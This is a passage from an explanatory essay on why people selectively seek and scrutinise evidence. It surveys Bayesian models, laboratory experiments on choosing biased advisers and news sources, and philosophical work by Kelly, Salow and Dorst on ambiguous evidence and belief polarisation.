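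Rabin and Schrag acknowledge that if processing information takes effort, it is natural for people to stop once they are sure enough, and that this can be consistent with Bayesian reasoning. But they thought the psychological evidence showed something stronger. They relied partly on the 1979 death penalty experiment, whose polarisation result has not held up well since.

Rabin and Schrag also remark that their results would be much the same if the person overlooked incongruent clues instead of misreading them. So the main difference from Vaccari's model is why the person loses evidence and whether she knows it. Hanna decides whether to pay for the costly clue before she knows which way it goes, and she knows when she has skipped it, whereas Rabin and Schrag's person loses evidence because it is incongruent and doesn't realise it.

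Two tests could distinguish Hanna from someone who misreads evidence. If her priors are sound, 78 per cent of the claims to which she assigns a probability of 0.78 should turn out to be true, whereas the person who misreads evidence will be overconfident on average. Cheaper clues or higher stakes would make Hanna check both kinds of evidence, but they would make no difference in Rabin and Schrag's model, because the chance of misreading is fixed.

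### Do people buy clues this way?

*Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty* (Schulz, Rollwage and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that closely resembles Vaccari's bet. Across two studies, 734 American adults saw two flickering boxes, judged which contained more dots, and said how confident they were. They could then give up 5 or 20 points for a clearer look before giving a final answer, which earned 100 points if it was right. People chose the clearer look less often when they were confident and when it required more points, as the model predicts.

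*The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* describes a similar result for French participants who judged whether news headlines on contentious topics were true. When they were less confident, they were more willing to pay a small fee to find out.

Schulz and colleagues also found that more dogmatic people paid for fewer looks, especially when they were unsure, and so earned less. The relationship was weak, explaining only about 1 per cent of the differences in dogmatism. But it suggests that some people check too little even when they have no side to defend, since participants presumably had no preference about which box had more dots.

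These results support the part of the model about confidence, but they do not show whether people check incongruent evidence more than congruent evidence. Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin (2025) come closer to testing that in *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions*. They asked 3,200 people to judge whether candidates had scored above a certain level on a maths and science test, and told them that either 40 or 60 per cent of people of the candidate's gender had done so. Half the participants could then buy up to five clues about each candidate, for 5 cents each. Each clue was right 75 per cent of the time, and a correct judgement could earn a bonus of $7.

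Participants were 3 percentage points less likely to buy another clue when the first one matched what they had been told about the candidate's group than when it did not. After the second clue, the difference was 8 points. Vaccari predicts this pattern, and it appeared here in people with little reason to want any particular answer. But the effect is small, and it disappeared for later clues.

Other results fit the model less well. Someone maximising her expected earnings would have bought at least three clues about every candidate, but participants bought 2.3 on average and none in a quarter of cases. After the first clue, the difference appeared only when men and women in the group of candidates had different success rates. In the model, only the candidate's own chance of success should matter, not how it compares with someone else's.

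Coffman and colleagues admit that they could not measure the mental effort of using a clue, so they can't fully rule out that participants were behaving optimally. More generally, unless researchers measure the effort of paying attention separately, they can explain almost any failure to look by assuming that the effort was great enough. People may also misjudge what information is worth. According to *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update* (2025), a 2018 experiment by Ambuehl and Li found that people undervalue improvements in the quality of a signal because they do not update their beliefs as Bayesians would.

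### A reader with no decision to make

Hanna checks incongruent clues because they might change her bet. Most people who read an article about rent control have no decision that depends on it. Even if they vote on rent control, one vote will almost never decide the result. Taken literally, the model predicts that a reader with nothing at stake will spend no effort on an article, whether it supports or contradicts their view.

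Yet Edwards and Smith's students spent longer on opposing arguments even though no decision of their own depended on them. A defender of the model could plausibly say that the students wanted to rate the arguments accurately, or that people form opinions now because they may need them later. The two issues where Edwards and Smith did not find the usual pattern were among those the students cared least about. This may also be relevant, since selective scrutiny should disappear when the stakes are low, but students can care about an issue without having anything to gain from being right about it.

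Suppose Hanna just wants an accurate opinion, and her penalty is the square of the difference between her stated probability and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). The paid clue would then reduce her expected penalty by 0.083 after an incongruent free clue and by 0.048 after a congruent one. She would still have more reason to check incongruent evidence, but the paid clue would be worth less than twice as much in that case, instead of more than eight times as much. Every clue would also have some value, even to someone at 0.9, because any change in her belief would bring it closer to the truth on average.

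So the model's sharp contrast between checking and not checking depends on people having to choose a side. Kvam, Alaukik and colleagues found something similar in *Rational inference strategies and the genesis of polarization and extremism* (2022), where they asked people to advise an imaginary alien civilisation. Some chose between two policies, and others estimated how much better one was than the other. Everyone could look at as much information as they liked, and on average it favoured neither policy. Those who estimated the difference looked at more information and ended up with less extreme views.

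Some people also read out of curiosity. *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026) measured this by asking what students would pay for information when they had no chance of admission and so could not use it. Vaccari's model leaves this motive out, and it is hard to predict whether curiosity would draw people towards opposing arguments or agreeable ones.

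### What Hanna can predict about herself

Before she sees any clues, Hanna can work out that she has a 0.54 chance of ending with 0.78 confidence in her view, a 0.26 chance of ending with 0.86 and a 0.20 chance of ending with 0.28. She is therefore 80 per cent likely to become surer of her view. That chance would be only 62 per cent if she always read both clues, so checking selectively makes her more likely to feel confirmed.

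But the average of her possible final beliefs is still 0.70. The martingale property holds because she updates correctly on everything she reads and draws no conclusion from what she skips.

The model therefore cannot explain people who expect their opinions to shift, on average, in a particular direction, as Dorst did with the two books on his shelf.

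## Choosing between two biased advisers

Hanna could choose how much to read but not whose side to hear, because neither of her clues came from a source that favoured a side. Taber and Lodge's students could choose their sources, and they mostly opened arguments from groups on their own side. Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, showed that someone who wants only to decide well may have good reason to prefer an adviser who shares her leaning. He did not assume that such advice is easier to get or valuable in itself.

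Suppose a mayor is inclined to build a tram line and has time to talk to one engineer. One engineer loves trams and recommends them unless a plan is hopeless. The other dislikes trams and objects to almost every plan. If the mayor asks the sceptic, she will build the line whether he approves or objects, because she learns little from an objection he would probably have made to a good plan too. She would do better to ask the enthusiast, because if even he advises against the line, she will cancel it.

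*When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies Calvert's argument to foreign policy, where leaders have to answer for their mistakes. A biased adviser who makes an unexpected recommendation can warn a leader of the harm a policy would do in a way that a neutral adviser cannot.

### When to ask the other side

The argument can fail if the opposing adviser is much more reliable than the friendly one. Montanari and Nunnari work out how much more reliable he has to be in *Audi Alteram Partem* (2024). In their model, a person bets on whether a ball is blue or red and thinks blue more likely, with prior π. She can consult one of two sources, Blue or Red, for free.

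If the ball is blue, the Blue source always reports blue. If the ball is red, it still reports blue with probability λ<sub>B</sub>, its error rate, and otherwise reports red. So if the Blue source reports red, the ball must be red. The Red source works the same way with the colours swapped, and its error rate is λ<sub>R</sub>.

If she consults the Blue source and follows it, she loses only when the ball is red and the source is wrong, so she wins with probability 1 − (1 − π)λ<sub>B</sub>. If she consults the Red source and follows it, she wins with probability 1 − πλ<sub>R</sub>. If that is less than π, she does better to ignore the source and bet on blue. She should therefore choose the Red source only if

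λ<sub>R</sub> < ((1 − π) ÷ π) × λ<sub>B</sub>.

With a prior of 0.6, the Red source's error rate must be less than two-thirds of the Blue source's. With a prior of 0.8, it must be less than a quarter of the Blue source's. The table shows her chance of winning in the four cases that Montanari and Nunnari tested.

| Prior for blue | Blue source's error rate | Red source's error rate | Chance of winning with Blue | Chance of winning with Red |
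|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

In the last row, she should still choose the Blue source, even though the Red source has less than half its error rate. The Blue source makes mistakes only about red balls, which are one in five, while the Red source makes mistakes about blue balls. If the Red source reported red, her belief in blue would fall from 0.8 to 0.55, which would not change her bet.

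Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018), in *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, point out that choosing a neutral source because it seems safer can be a mistake. Suppose a neutral source is wrong a quarter of the time whatever the colour of the ball, while the Blue source is wrong half the time about red balls and never about blue ones. Someone with a prior of 0.6 that the ball is blue would win 75 per cent of the time by following the neutral source and 80 per cent by following the Blue one. With a prior of 0.8, the neutral source would be no use to her, because she could win 80 per cent of the time by always guessing blue.

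Lopsided errors also change how much confident people can gain from a source. The neighbour who was 90 per cent sure about the bus lane gained nothing from a report that was right 80 per cent of the time, whether the lane succeeded or failed. A friendly source that correctly reports every success and detects half of all failures would raise his chance of winning from 90 to 95 per cent.

With both error rates at 0.5, the friendly source's advantage over the opposing one is greatest when the prior is about two-thirds, and it shrinks as the person becomes more certain. This fits Hart and colleagues' finding that confident people had a weaker preference for agreeable information, which was hard to explain with evenly accurate clues.

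But a friendly source is useful only if it sometimes disagrees. If the Blue source always reported blue, consulting it would leave her chance of winning at π. This makes it hard to defend Taber and Lodge's students on these grounds. Nobody expects Citizens Against Handguns to argue against gun control, so a student who opened only that group's arguments was very unlikely to be looking for disagreement.

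### Advice without the details

An adviser often knows a great deal but passes on only a recommendation. Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, argues that this gives people another reason to prefer like-minded advisers. Someone with a strong prior needs strong evidence to change their mind, so an adviser who recommends the alternative on slight evidence isn't much help to them.

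For example, suppose the mayor thinks the tram line has a 0.75 probability of paying for itself, and that an engineer's study has four possible results.

| Result of the study | Chance if the line would pay | Chance if it would not | Mayor's belief if she saw the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence for the line | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.92 |
| Weak evidence for | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Weak evidence against | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
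| Strong evidence against | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.43 |

Only strong evidence against the line should stop her. If an engineer advises against the line whenever the evidence is at all unfavourable, his objection lowers her belief to 0.56, and she builds anyway. An enthusiast who objects only when the evidence against the line is strong is more useful. If she follows his advice, she makes the right decision 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent without advice. She would do no better by reading the whole study herself.

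When the evidence is weakly against the line, the enthusiast still recommends building it, and the mayor's belief rises to 0.82, although the study itself would have lowered it to 0.67. Suppose an opponent of the line starts at 0.25 and has a like-minded adviser, who recommends building only on strong favourable evidence. That adviser tells him not to build, and his belief falls to 0.18. Their beliefs move apart whenever the evidence is weak in either direction, which happens half the time.

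Both use Bayes' rule correctly, and each has chosen the best adviser for their decision. Suen concludes that this kind of advice tends to reinforce people's priors and can polarise opinion. It also slows learning, and if information is costly, the bias can become permanent.

Nimark and Sundaresan (2019), in *Inattention and belief polarization*, reach a similar conclusion using a model in which people choose what kind of signal to receive. People in the model choose signals more likely to reinforce what they already believe. The more precise their priors, the less informative the signals they choose, and people who are sure enough choose signals that carry no information.

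The attention cost from the previous section, which is proportional to the uncertainty removed, produces much the same pattern in a simple case. Suppose that removing one bit of uncertainty costs half of what a right bet pays. For anyone who starts between 0.2 and 0.8, the best signal leaves her at exactly 0.2 or 0.8, while anyone who starts beyond 0.8 doesn't look. Someone who starts at 0.5 is equally likely to end at either. Someone who starts at 0.7 has a five in six chance of ending at 0.8, because her average posterior must equal her prior.

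### How people choose in the laboratory

Montanari and Nunnari tested their rule in 2017 with 201 Americans, who guessed the colour of a ball drawn from an urn of ten. Before each of five guesses, participants chose whether to consult a Blue or a Red expert. Some experts knew the colour and reported it truthfully, while the rest always named their own colour. Participants knew how many experts of each kind there were, so they did not have to infer reliability from agreement. They also had no reason to care which colour came up. They were paid $1 for taking part and another $1 if their guess in a randomly chosen round was correct.

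The table shows how often participants chose the Blue expert, who leaned the same way as their prior. The last two columns show how much an ideal Bayesian would expect to improve on simply betting on blue, and how much participants actually improved on it.

| Prior for blue | More reliable expert | Best choice | Share of decisions for Blue | Possible gain (points) | Actual gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
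| 0.6 | Neither | Blue | 66% | 20 | 7 |
| 0.8 | Neither | Blue | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| 0.6 | Red | Red | 24% | 22 | 15 |
| 0.8 | Red | Blue | 24% | 6 | −3 |

When the experts were equally reliable, most people chose the one who shared their leaning, as they should in theory. When the Red expert was more reliable, in theory nobody should have chosen Blue at a prior of 0.6 and everybody should have at 0.8. In both cases, 24 per cent chose Blue. People seem to have looked for the more reliable expert and given the prior almost no weight. In the last row, they did slightly worse than if they had ignored the experts, though the difference is within the margin of error.

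Participants also made poor use of surprising advice, which is the whole reason for consulting a friendly adviser. When the Blue expert said red, the ball was certainly red, yet participants guessed blue about 15 per cent of the time even in the treatment where they handled this best, which had a prior of 0.8 and equally reliable experts.

People might also choose an expert simply for being like-minded, and in three of Montanari and Nunnari's four treatments this would lead to the same choices as good reasoning. Charness and colleagues separated these two explanations by varying the kind of bias. In half of their main problems, an adviser could make false reports, as in Montanari and Nunnari's model. In the other half, advisers never said anything false but sometimes said nothing.

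Suppose the ball is green with probability 0.7 and otherwise orange. A green-leaning adviser reveals a green ball 70 per cent of the time and an orange ball only 30 per cent of the time. An orange-leaning adviser does the reverse. A person who consults the orange-leaning adviser should guess green if the adviser is silent. She will then be wrong only when an orange ball goes unreported, which happens 9 per cent of the time. With the green-leaning adviser, she would be wrong 21 per cent of the time, whichever colour she guessed after a silence.

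She should therefore consult the adviser who leans against her. If the advisers instead gave false reports 30 per cent of the time when the truth went against their leaning, she would be wrong 9 per cent of the time with the green-leaning adviser and 21 per cent with the orange-leaning one. In both cases she wants to find out when the ball is orange. An adviser who is eager to say orange is more useful for this when advisers withhold reports, but one who is reluctant to say it is more useful when they make false reports.

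The 344 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara could win $10 for a correct guess. In two check questions, where one adviser was plainly a noisier version of the other, they chose the better one 89 per cent of the time. They chose the better adviser 64 per cent of the time when the bias came from false reports, but only 52 per cent when it came from silence, barely above the 50 per cent expected from choosing at random.

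These averages don't show that most participants followed one of four rules fairly consistently. About 70 per cent followed a single rule in at least ten of their twelve choices, compared with about 8 per cent of simulated participants who chose at random. The table shows how that 70 per cent divided among the four rules.

| Rule | Choice when advisers may report falsely | Choice when advisers may stay silent | Share |
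|---|---|---|---|
| Best choice | Agreeing | Opposing | 35% |
| Always seek agreement | Agreeing | Agreeing | 35% |
| Always seek disagreement | Opposing | Opposing | 17% |
| Seek conclusive reports | Opposing | Agreeing | 13% |

Among the 31 per cent who followed a rule without exception, 47 per cent sought agreement and 28 per cent always made the best choice.

Charness and colleagues also assigned advisers to some participants and had them make guesses. People who always sought agreement guessed better with the adviser they would have rejected. They achieved 41 per cent of the possible improvement over the prior with the advisers they chose, but would have achieved 77 per cent with the better adviser each time. So an inability to use the advice doesn't explain why they avoided opposing advisers.

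Many participants knew which rule they were following and thought it was a good one, and those who did worse on a short reasoning test were more likely to follow a poor rule. Nobody had a stake in green or orange, and the prior changed from round to round. This is good evidence that people can seek agreement because they misjudge which source is more informative, even when they don't wish for anything to be true. Wishes may still matter when the subject is abortion or gun control.

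### Looking for proof and looking for disproof

People usually have more than one chance to learn something. In *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention*, Che and Mierendorff (2018) consider someone who can keep searching for as long as she chooses to, and who decides at each moment whether to look for conclusive evidence that her leaning is right or that it is wrong. For example, a mathematician who is fairly sure of a theorem might check her proof for errors, while one who is less sure might still be trying to find a proof.

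A biased adviser's report is conclusive only when it goes against the adviser's bias, so a person looking for disproof of her view follows the adviser who shares it. She is waiting to hear that she is wrong, though she may look as if she wants to hear that she is right. As long as no such report arrives, she becomes surer of her view. Someone looking for proof follows the opposing adviser and becomes less sure while she waits to hear that she is right.

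Che and Mierendorff give an example in which a person can search at most twice. The payoff is 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, and each search reduces it by 0.125. If the proof a person is looking for exists, a search finds it 85 per cent of the time. The table shows the expected payoff for people with different levels of confidence, assuming that they search again only when doing so raises their expected payoff.

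| Belief in the likelier answer | Decide at once | Look first for disproof | Look first for proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.400 | 0.785 | 0.793 |
| 0.85 | 0.700 | 0.830 | 0.802 |
| 0.95 | 0.900 | 0.860 | 0.836 |

At 0.85, the person should look for disproof. She can stop after one search even if she finds none, and she will be right about 98 per cent of the time. Looking for proof would make her only slightly more accurate, and she would need a second search more than a quarter of the time. At 0.70, one search for disproof would make her right 95.5 per cent of the time. Looking for proof first would raise this to 98.4 per cent, because if she found none, she would be unsure enough to search again. The extra accuracy is just worth the extra searching. She should switch from looking for proof to looking for disproof at about 0.73, and at 0.93 searching stops being worthwhile.

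The payoffs are close, so someone who chose the wrong kind of search would lose little. But the same pattern holds in the full model, where the person can search indefinitely. When searching is very burdensome, she decides at once. When the burden is moderate, she looks for disproof unless she is already sure enough to decide. When it is light, fairly confident people look for disproof and stop once they are sure enough, while unsure people look for proof. If they find none, they eventually split their attention equally between the two sources until one provides conclusive evidence.

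Che and Mierendorff apply this to voters. Those with fairly strong views follow media that lean their way, which usually strengthens their views, so they keep following the same media. When the media are informative enough, moderates instead follow outlets that lean against them, become less certain, and end up following both sides. They take longer to make up their minds than partisans, but they are more likely to be right.

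Zhong (2019), in *Optimal Dynamic Information Acquisition*, lets the person design any search, at a cost that rises with how fast it reduces her uncertainty. He finds that she should always look for proof of what she already thinks likely. For instance, a firm choosing between technologies should give the most promising one a test that is hard to pass, and adopt it as soon as it passes. As long as the technology keeps failing, the firm grows less confident in it and makes the test harder.

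This result depends on Zhong's assumption that a payoff is worth less the later it comes. That favours searches with a good chance of ending at once, even if they sometimes take a long time. If each day of delay instead reduces the payoff by a fixed amount, every way of searching that he considers does equally well. Discounting makes sense for a firm whose research takes years, but it hardly matters for someone who spends an evening reading about rent control, so Zhong's model gives her no real reason to search one way or the other.

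Zhong disagrees with Che and Mierendorff about how fairly confident people look for evidence because the two models give people different options. In Zhong's model, a confident person can get confirmation sooner by accepting weaker evidence. In Che and Mierendorff's, she can't speed up the search, and Zhong argues that looking for disproof is then the closest substitute for quick confirmation.

### What voters want from a newspaper

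Participants in laboratory experiments know how often each source is wrong, but newspaper readers have to guess, and they may trust a paper simply because it agrees with them. In *The Demand for News*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024) therefore changed what people believed about a real newspaper, the *Boston Herald*, and measured whether they wanted to read more of it.

About 5,000 Americans who had voted for Joe Biden or Donald Trump in 2020 took part in the study. In one experiment, participants learned that the non-partisan Congressional Budget Office had estimated that a $15 minimum wage would lift 900,000 people out of poverty but eliminate 1.4 million jobs. The *Herald* had published one article that gave both figures and another that gave only the job losses. Each participant heard about one article, chosen at random, and could then sign up for a free weekly newsletter of the *Herald*'s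 top stories on economic policy.

The other experiment worked the same way for a Republican healthcare plan. This time the one-sided article favoured the Democrats, reporting that the plan would leave more than 20 million more people uninsured but omitting that it would cut the deficit by over $100 billion.

The table compares people who heard about a one-sided article with those who heard about a balanced one. Between 16 and 19 per cent of the people in the balanced groups signed up.

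| | Article favoured Republicans | Article favoured Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Biden voters: perceived accuracy (standard deviations) | −0.90 | −0.72 |
| Biden voters: sign-ups (percentage points) | −8.6 | −2.6 |
| Trump voters: perceived accuracy (standard deviations) | −0.17 | −0.54 |
| Trump voters: sign-ups (percentage points) | +0.5 | −5.2 |

After hearing about a one-sided article, both groups expected the newsletter to be less accurate, even when the article favoured their own side. But sign-ups fell clearly only when the article favoured the other side. The changes when it favoured their own side, −2.6 and +0.5, could easily be due to chance. If people had cared only about accuracy, the article favouring Democrats should have put off Biden voters, who thought it made the newsletter much less accurate.

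Chopra and colleagues estimate that people's decisions gave a weight of about 0.41 to accuracy and about 0.59 to confirming their views. The estimate is rough enough that equal weights would also fit the data. Still, it suggests that people cared about confirmation but also about accuracy, even though political news has little practical use for most of them.

The *Herald*'s one-sided articles left out facts but made no false claims. In Charness and colleagues' problems with advisers who withhold facts, someone who wants to decide well should consult the side she disagrees with, because it is more likely to report what would change her mind. The voters instead consulted the side they agreed with.

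Suen's argument offers some defence of choosing a like-minded paper, since a reader who can't take in every fact might sensibly leave the selection to one that shares her outlook. Chopra and colleagues accept that their main results could in theory be consistent with this reasoning. But when they asked people to explain in their own words why they had or hadn't signed up, few gave reasons like this. These answers can't settle the question, because people can report only the motives they are aware of.

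## Looking for flaws in an opposing study

A voter who has chosen her newspaper must still decide how closely to read each article. In Vaccari's model, people check opposing evidence when it might change their bet. Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), defends the same habit with an argument that doesn't rely on bets or prices. He thinks it is reasonable to give surprising findings more attention because attention is limited. Like Edwards and Smith, he points to scientists, who work hardest on the results that don't fit their theory.

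He thinks that how long a reader should spend on a study is a practical question, which can depend on whether she has a plane to catch, but that what she should believe afterwards depends only on her evidence.

He illustrates the difference with Cebes, who in Plato's *Phaedo* hears Socrates argue that the soul is immortal. Suppose Cebes is sure that the soul is mortal. He might conclude that the argument must contain a flaw and look no further. Or he might suspect a flaw for the same reason, examine the argument more carefully than he otherwise would, and find that Socrates has used a word in two senses. In both cases he would have accepted the argument if he had started out neutral. But if he finds the flaw, he has a reason to reject the argument that would be just as good for someone who believed in immortality.

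Kelly thinks dismissing the argument without finding a flaw is usually a mistake, because it makes a person's beliefs depend on the order in which she hears the evidence. If two equally reliable experts disagree, she will side with whichever she asked first, even if she went to him first only because his office was nearer. The Bayesian reader who distrusted an unknown institute for disagreeing with her does not make this mistake, because she ends up with the same beliefs whichever report she reads first.

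Two people who look for different flaws also end up with different evidence. Suppose a supporter and an opponent of the death penalty both learn that a state with the penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour without it. The supporter already has an explanation and moves on. The opponent looks for another explanation and finds that the neighbour has a much younger population. How strongly a fact supports a hypothesis depends on what other explanations a person knows of, so the opponent should be less persuaded by the murder figures. If this happens with study after study, their views can move further apart even though each responds sensibly to what they know.

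### Knowing that the search was one-sided

Kelly limits this defence to people who don't realise what they are doing. He imagines someone who hears about a man called Leopold only from an informant who passes on the bad news and holds back the good. The listener can reasonably think badly of Leopold until she finds out how the informant selects the news. Similarly, a reader who learns that she looks for flaws mainly in the evidence against a view should become less confident in that view.

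Suppose a reader carefully checks ten studies that oppose her view for flaws and skims ten that support it. Five studies on each side are flawed, and a careful check finds half the flaws. She will know of two or three flaws in the opposing studies and perhaps none in the supporting ones. If she is aware of how she searched, she cannot use this difference to judge which side has better studies.

She should also learn from searches that fail. If an opposing study has a 1/2 probability of being flawed, there is a 1/4 probability that she will find a flaw and a 3/4 probability that she won't. If she doesn't find one, her probability that the study is flawed should fall from 1/2 to 1/3, so she should take the study more seriously. The average of the possible results, 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3, is still 1/2. If she updates in this way, she can look for flaws only in opposing studies, however many she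 reads, without expecting to become surer of her views.

McWilliams (2021), in *Evidentialism and belief polarization*, accepts Kelly's account of how people polarise but disagrees with him about whether the resulting beliefs are justified. Evidentialism is the view that whether a belief is justified depends only on the person's evidence. Kelly concludes that beliefs formed through one-sided scrutiny can be justified on this view, but McWilliams argues that on plausible versions of it they are not. She points to objections that the person would have noticed on further reflection if their motives had been different.

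The obvious reply is that an objection nobody has thought of is not part of anyone's evidence. McWilliams accepts, in another work from the same year, *Affective polarization, evidence, and evidentialism*, that an evidentialist theory which considers only the evidence a person has at the time would not count such beliefs as unjustified. She takes this as a reason to doubt that the theory is complete.

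### Can anyone plan to be persuaded?

Suppose someone wants to believe that her colleagues like her, whether or not they do. She could talk mostly to people likely to speak well of her. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought something like this could work, and suggested that people who want to believe in God might read books by believers and avoid books by atheists.

Salow (*The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, 2018) argues that seeking out evidence in order to become more confident in a view cannot work for someone who knows what she is doing and responds properly to her evidence. He compares her to a juror who has just heard the case for the prosecution. The juror knew that everything she heard would be incriminating, so it should make her surer of the defendant's guilt only if the case was stronger than she expected. Likewise, reading a creationist book should make someone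 more confident in evolution if its objections are weaker than she expected. But she can't expect them to be weaker than she expects, so she can't expect the book to make her more confident.

Salow accepts that people can manipulate their own beliefs. Someone could print the arguments for a view in a clean font on good paper and the arguments against it in Comic Sans, and would probably find the first set more convincing. But this would work only because they failed to judge the evidence correctly. Salow also sets aside plans that rely on forgetting, such as asking a friend to say something flattering in a year.

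On this view, a person who can tell in advance which way a book will push his opinion is predicting his own mistake. Dorst thinks such predictions are too common, and too hard to disown, for mistakes to explain them all. One of his examples is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 was choosing between Oxford and Harvard for graduate study. Cohen had no opinion about whether philosophers can separate truths of meaning from truths of fact. Most Oxford students thought philosophers could, and most Harvard students thought they couldn't. Choosing Oxford gave Cohen no evidence on the question, but he could then predict which side he would take.

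Salow and Dorst disagree about whether people can always tell what they have learned. Salow considers a trick that would work if people can't always tell. The woman who wants to be popular finds a white wall and asks a well-informed friend to paint it red if her colleagues like her, and to shine a red light on it if they don't. She then looks at the wall. Some philosophers hold that a person who sees a red wall in good light learns that it is red, while a person fooled by the lighting learns only that it looks red. If so, she will either get proof that she is popular or learn nothing about whether she is. The confidence in her popularity that her evidence supports would start at 0.5 and either rise to 1 or stay the same, for an average of 0.75.

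Salow finds this absurd, and concludes that a person must always be able to tell from her evidence what that evidence is. The wall example does seem absurd, since the person in it knows exactly how the friend has arranged things. Dorst accepts that the two ideas are closely connected but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks people sometimes can't tell how they should respond to their evidence, and that this can make a foreseeable change of opinion rational.

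### When a search fails

Dorst works this out with the word puzzles from the first section. The letters P-A-ET, where each dash is a missing letter, can be completed to make "planet", while P-G-ER has no solution. In his example, Haley knows that someone has tossed a fair coin and will show her a solvable puzzle if it landed heads and an unsolvable one if it landed tails. She has seven seconds to look at the puzzle, then says how confident she is that the coin landed heads.

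If a puzzle has a solution, Haley finds it half the time. In the standard Bayesian model, she learns only whether she found a word, so the calculation is the same as for the flawed study. Her probability of heads ends up at either 1 or 1/3, and its expected value is 1/2.

Dorst thinks this leaves something out. Someone who gives up on -E-RT and then hears "heart" may feel she should have been more confident, because she knew the word all along. He therefore supposes that puzzles with solutions look subtly more like words, and that Haley can respond to this without being sure she has noticed it. If she finds no word, it is rational for her to be 2/3 confident that there is one when she has missed it, and 1/3 confident when there is none.

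| What happens | Chance | Standard model | Dorst's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a word and she finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average belief in a word | | 1/2 | 7/12 |

When Haley finds nothing, she can't be sure whether she should be 1/3 or 2/3 confident. Dorst calls evidence ambiguous when it is rational to be unsure what it is rational to think. Haley may know that she is 2/3 confident, but she can't know that this is the right response. It is right only when there is a word, so if she knew it was right, she would know there was a word.

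A successful search leaves no such doubt, which is why Haley's average belief rises. Her belief goes up by 0.33 on average if there is a word, and down by only 0.17 if there isn't. She can work this out before she starts, so she can expect to become more confident of heads even though she now thinks the coin is fair.

### Becoming more accurate and more biased

In Dorst's model, Haley's belief always moves towards the truth. Suppose her penalty is again the square of the difference between her probability and the truth. If she stayed at 1/2, it would be 0.25. If she searches, her expected penalty is 0.17 in the standard model and 0.08 in Dorst's. By her own estimate, she should want to search, even though she can predict which way the search will move her belief on average.

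Dorst counts a change of belief as rational only if the person would be willing, beforehand, to let her later self make any decision for her. This is the same as her expecting to become at least as accurate on every reasonable measure, not just one. It also rules out a set of bets, some before the change and some after, on which she would be certain to lose money.

He then proves that if people can always be sure what the rational response is, the changes that pass the test are exactly those that satisfy the martingale property. He also proves that the property must fail when a change passes the test but leaves a person unsure what the rational response is. So anyone who defends foreseeable shifts has to accept this kind of ambiguity or give up the test.

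Most earlier models do neither or give up the test. In Nimark and Sundaresan's model, people choose signals that tend to reinforce their views, but they can't expect their beliefs to change on average. In Rabin and Schrag's model, a person can drift towards a false belief, but only because she misreads clues, so she would be unwise to let her later self make her decisions.

### Word puzzles and urns

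Dorst ran an experiment to test whether ambiguity makes people's beliefs shift. Some participants saw word puzzles. For half of these participants, a puzzle with a solution meant that a coin had landed heads, and for the other half it meant tails. The remaining participants saw a marble drawn from one of two urns. One urn held a black marble and a red one, and the other held two red ones. A black marble showed which urn it came from, while a red one should have raised confidence in the all-red urn from 1/2 to 2/3.

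The urn task tests whether people respond too little to weak evidence of any kind. A failed word search and a red marble are both weak evidence, but there is no doubt about what the marble means. If people were simply ignoring weak evidence, they should have shifted their beliefs as much with the urns as with the puzzles.

Each participant saw evidence about four coin tosses. Among those who saw word puzzles, average confidence in heads was 57.7 per cent when solutions meant heads and 36.3 per cent when they meant tails. The model gives about 58 and 42 per cent. There was also a gap among people who saw marbles, but it was smaller. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the word-puzzle gap and the marble gap runs from about 7 to 23 percentage points.

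This is good evidence that a one-sided search can shift people's beliefs, but weaker evidence that this shift is justified. Someone who stayed at 50 per cent after every failed search would end up at 62.5 per cent on average. To do better, she would need to know how often she misses words, which is harder to judge than the contents of an urn. Participants may therefore have made a mistake with word puzzles that they made less often, or not at all, with marbles.

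The two models' predictions differ most for people who found nothing. In the standard model, they should be equally confident whether or not there was a word, while in Dorst's they should be more confident when there was one. Overall averages can't show this difference. Dorst also acknowledges that the results show only that he could predict the shift, not that the participants could.

### Choosing which study to attack

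Looking for a flaw is like looking for a word, in that finding one is usually easier to interpret than failing to find one. If the same model applies, someone who looks for flaws in an opposing study should on average become more confident that it is flawed, and so more confident in her own view. This holds even if she knows that she is searching selectively, a point on which Dorst disagrees with Kelly.

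Dorst suggests that someone might choose the opposing study because people are better at finding flaws in arguments against their views. He thinks this is partly because becoming convinced of something involves learning how to answer objections to it. Experiments by Jonathan Evans and colleagues in 1983 suggest that people spot fallacies more easily when they disbelieve the conclusion.

Suppose a reader has two conflicting studies, each with a 0.5 probability of being flawed. If a study is flawed, she has a 70 per cent chance of finding the flaw when she searches the opposing study, but only a 30 per cent chance when she searches the agreeable one. Under ordinary Bayesian updating, searching the opposing study reduces her expected penalty for misjudging whether it is flawed from 0.25 to 0.12, while searching the agreeable one reduces it only to 0.21. She should therefore search the opposing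 study, where she is more likely to find a flaw, even if she thinks the two studies are equally good.

A standard Bayesian would also choose to scrutinise the opposing study, but she would learn enough from failed searches for flaws to keep her average belief where it was. Ambiguity is needed only to explain why someone should expect their average belief to change.

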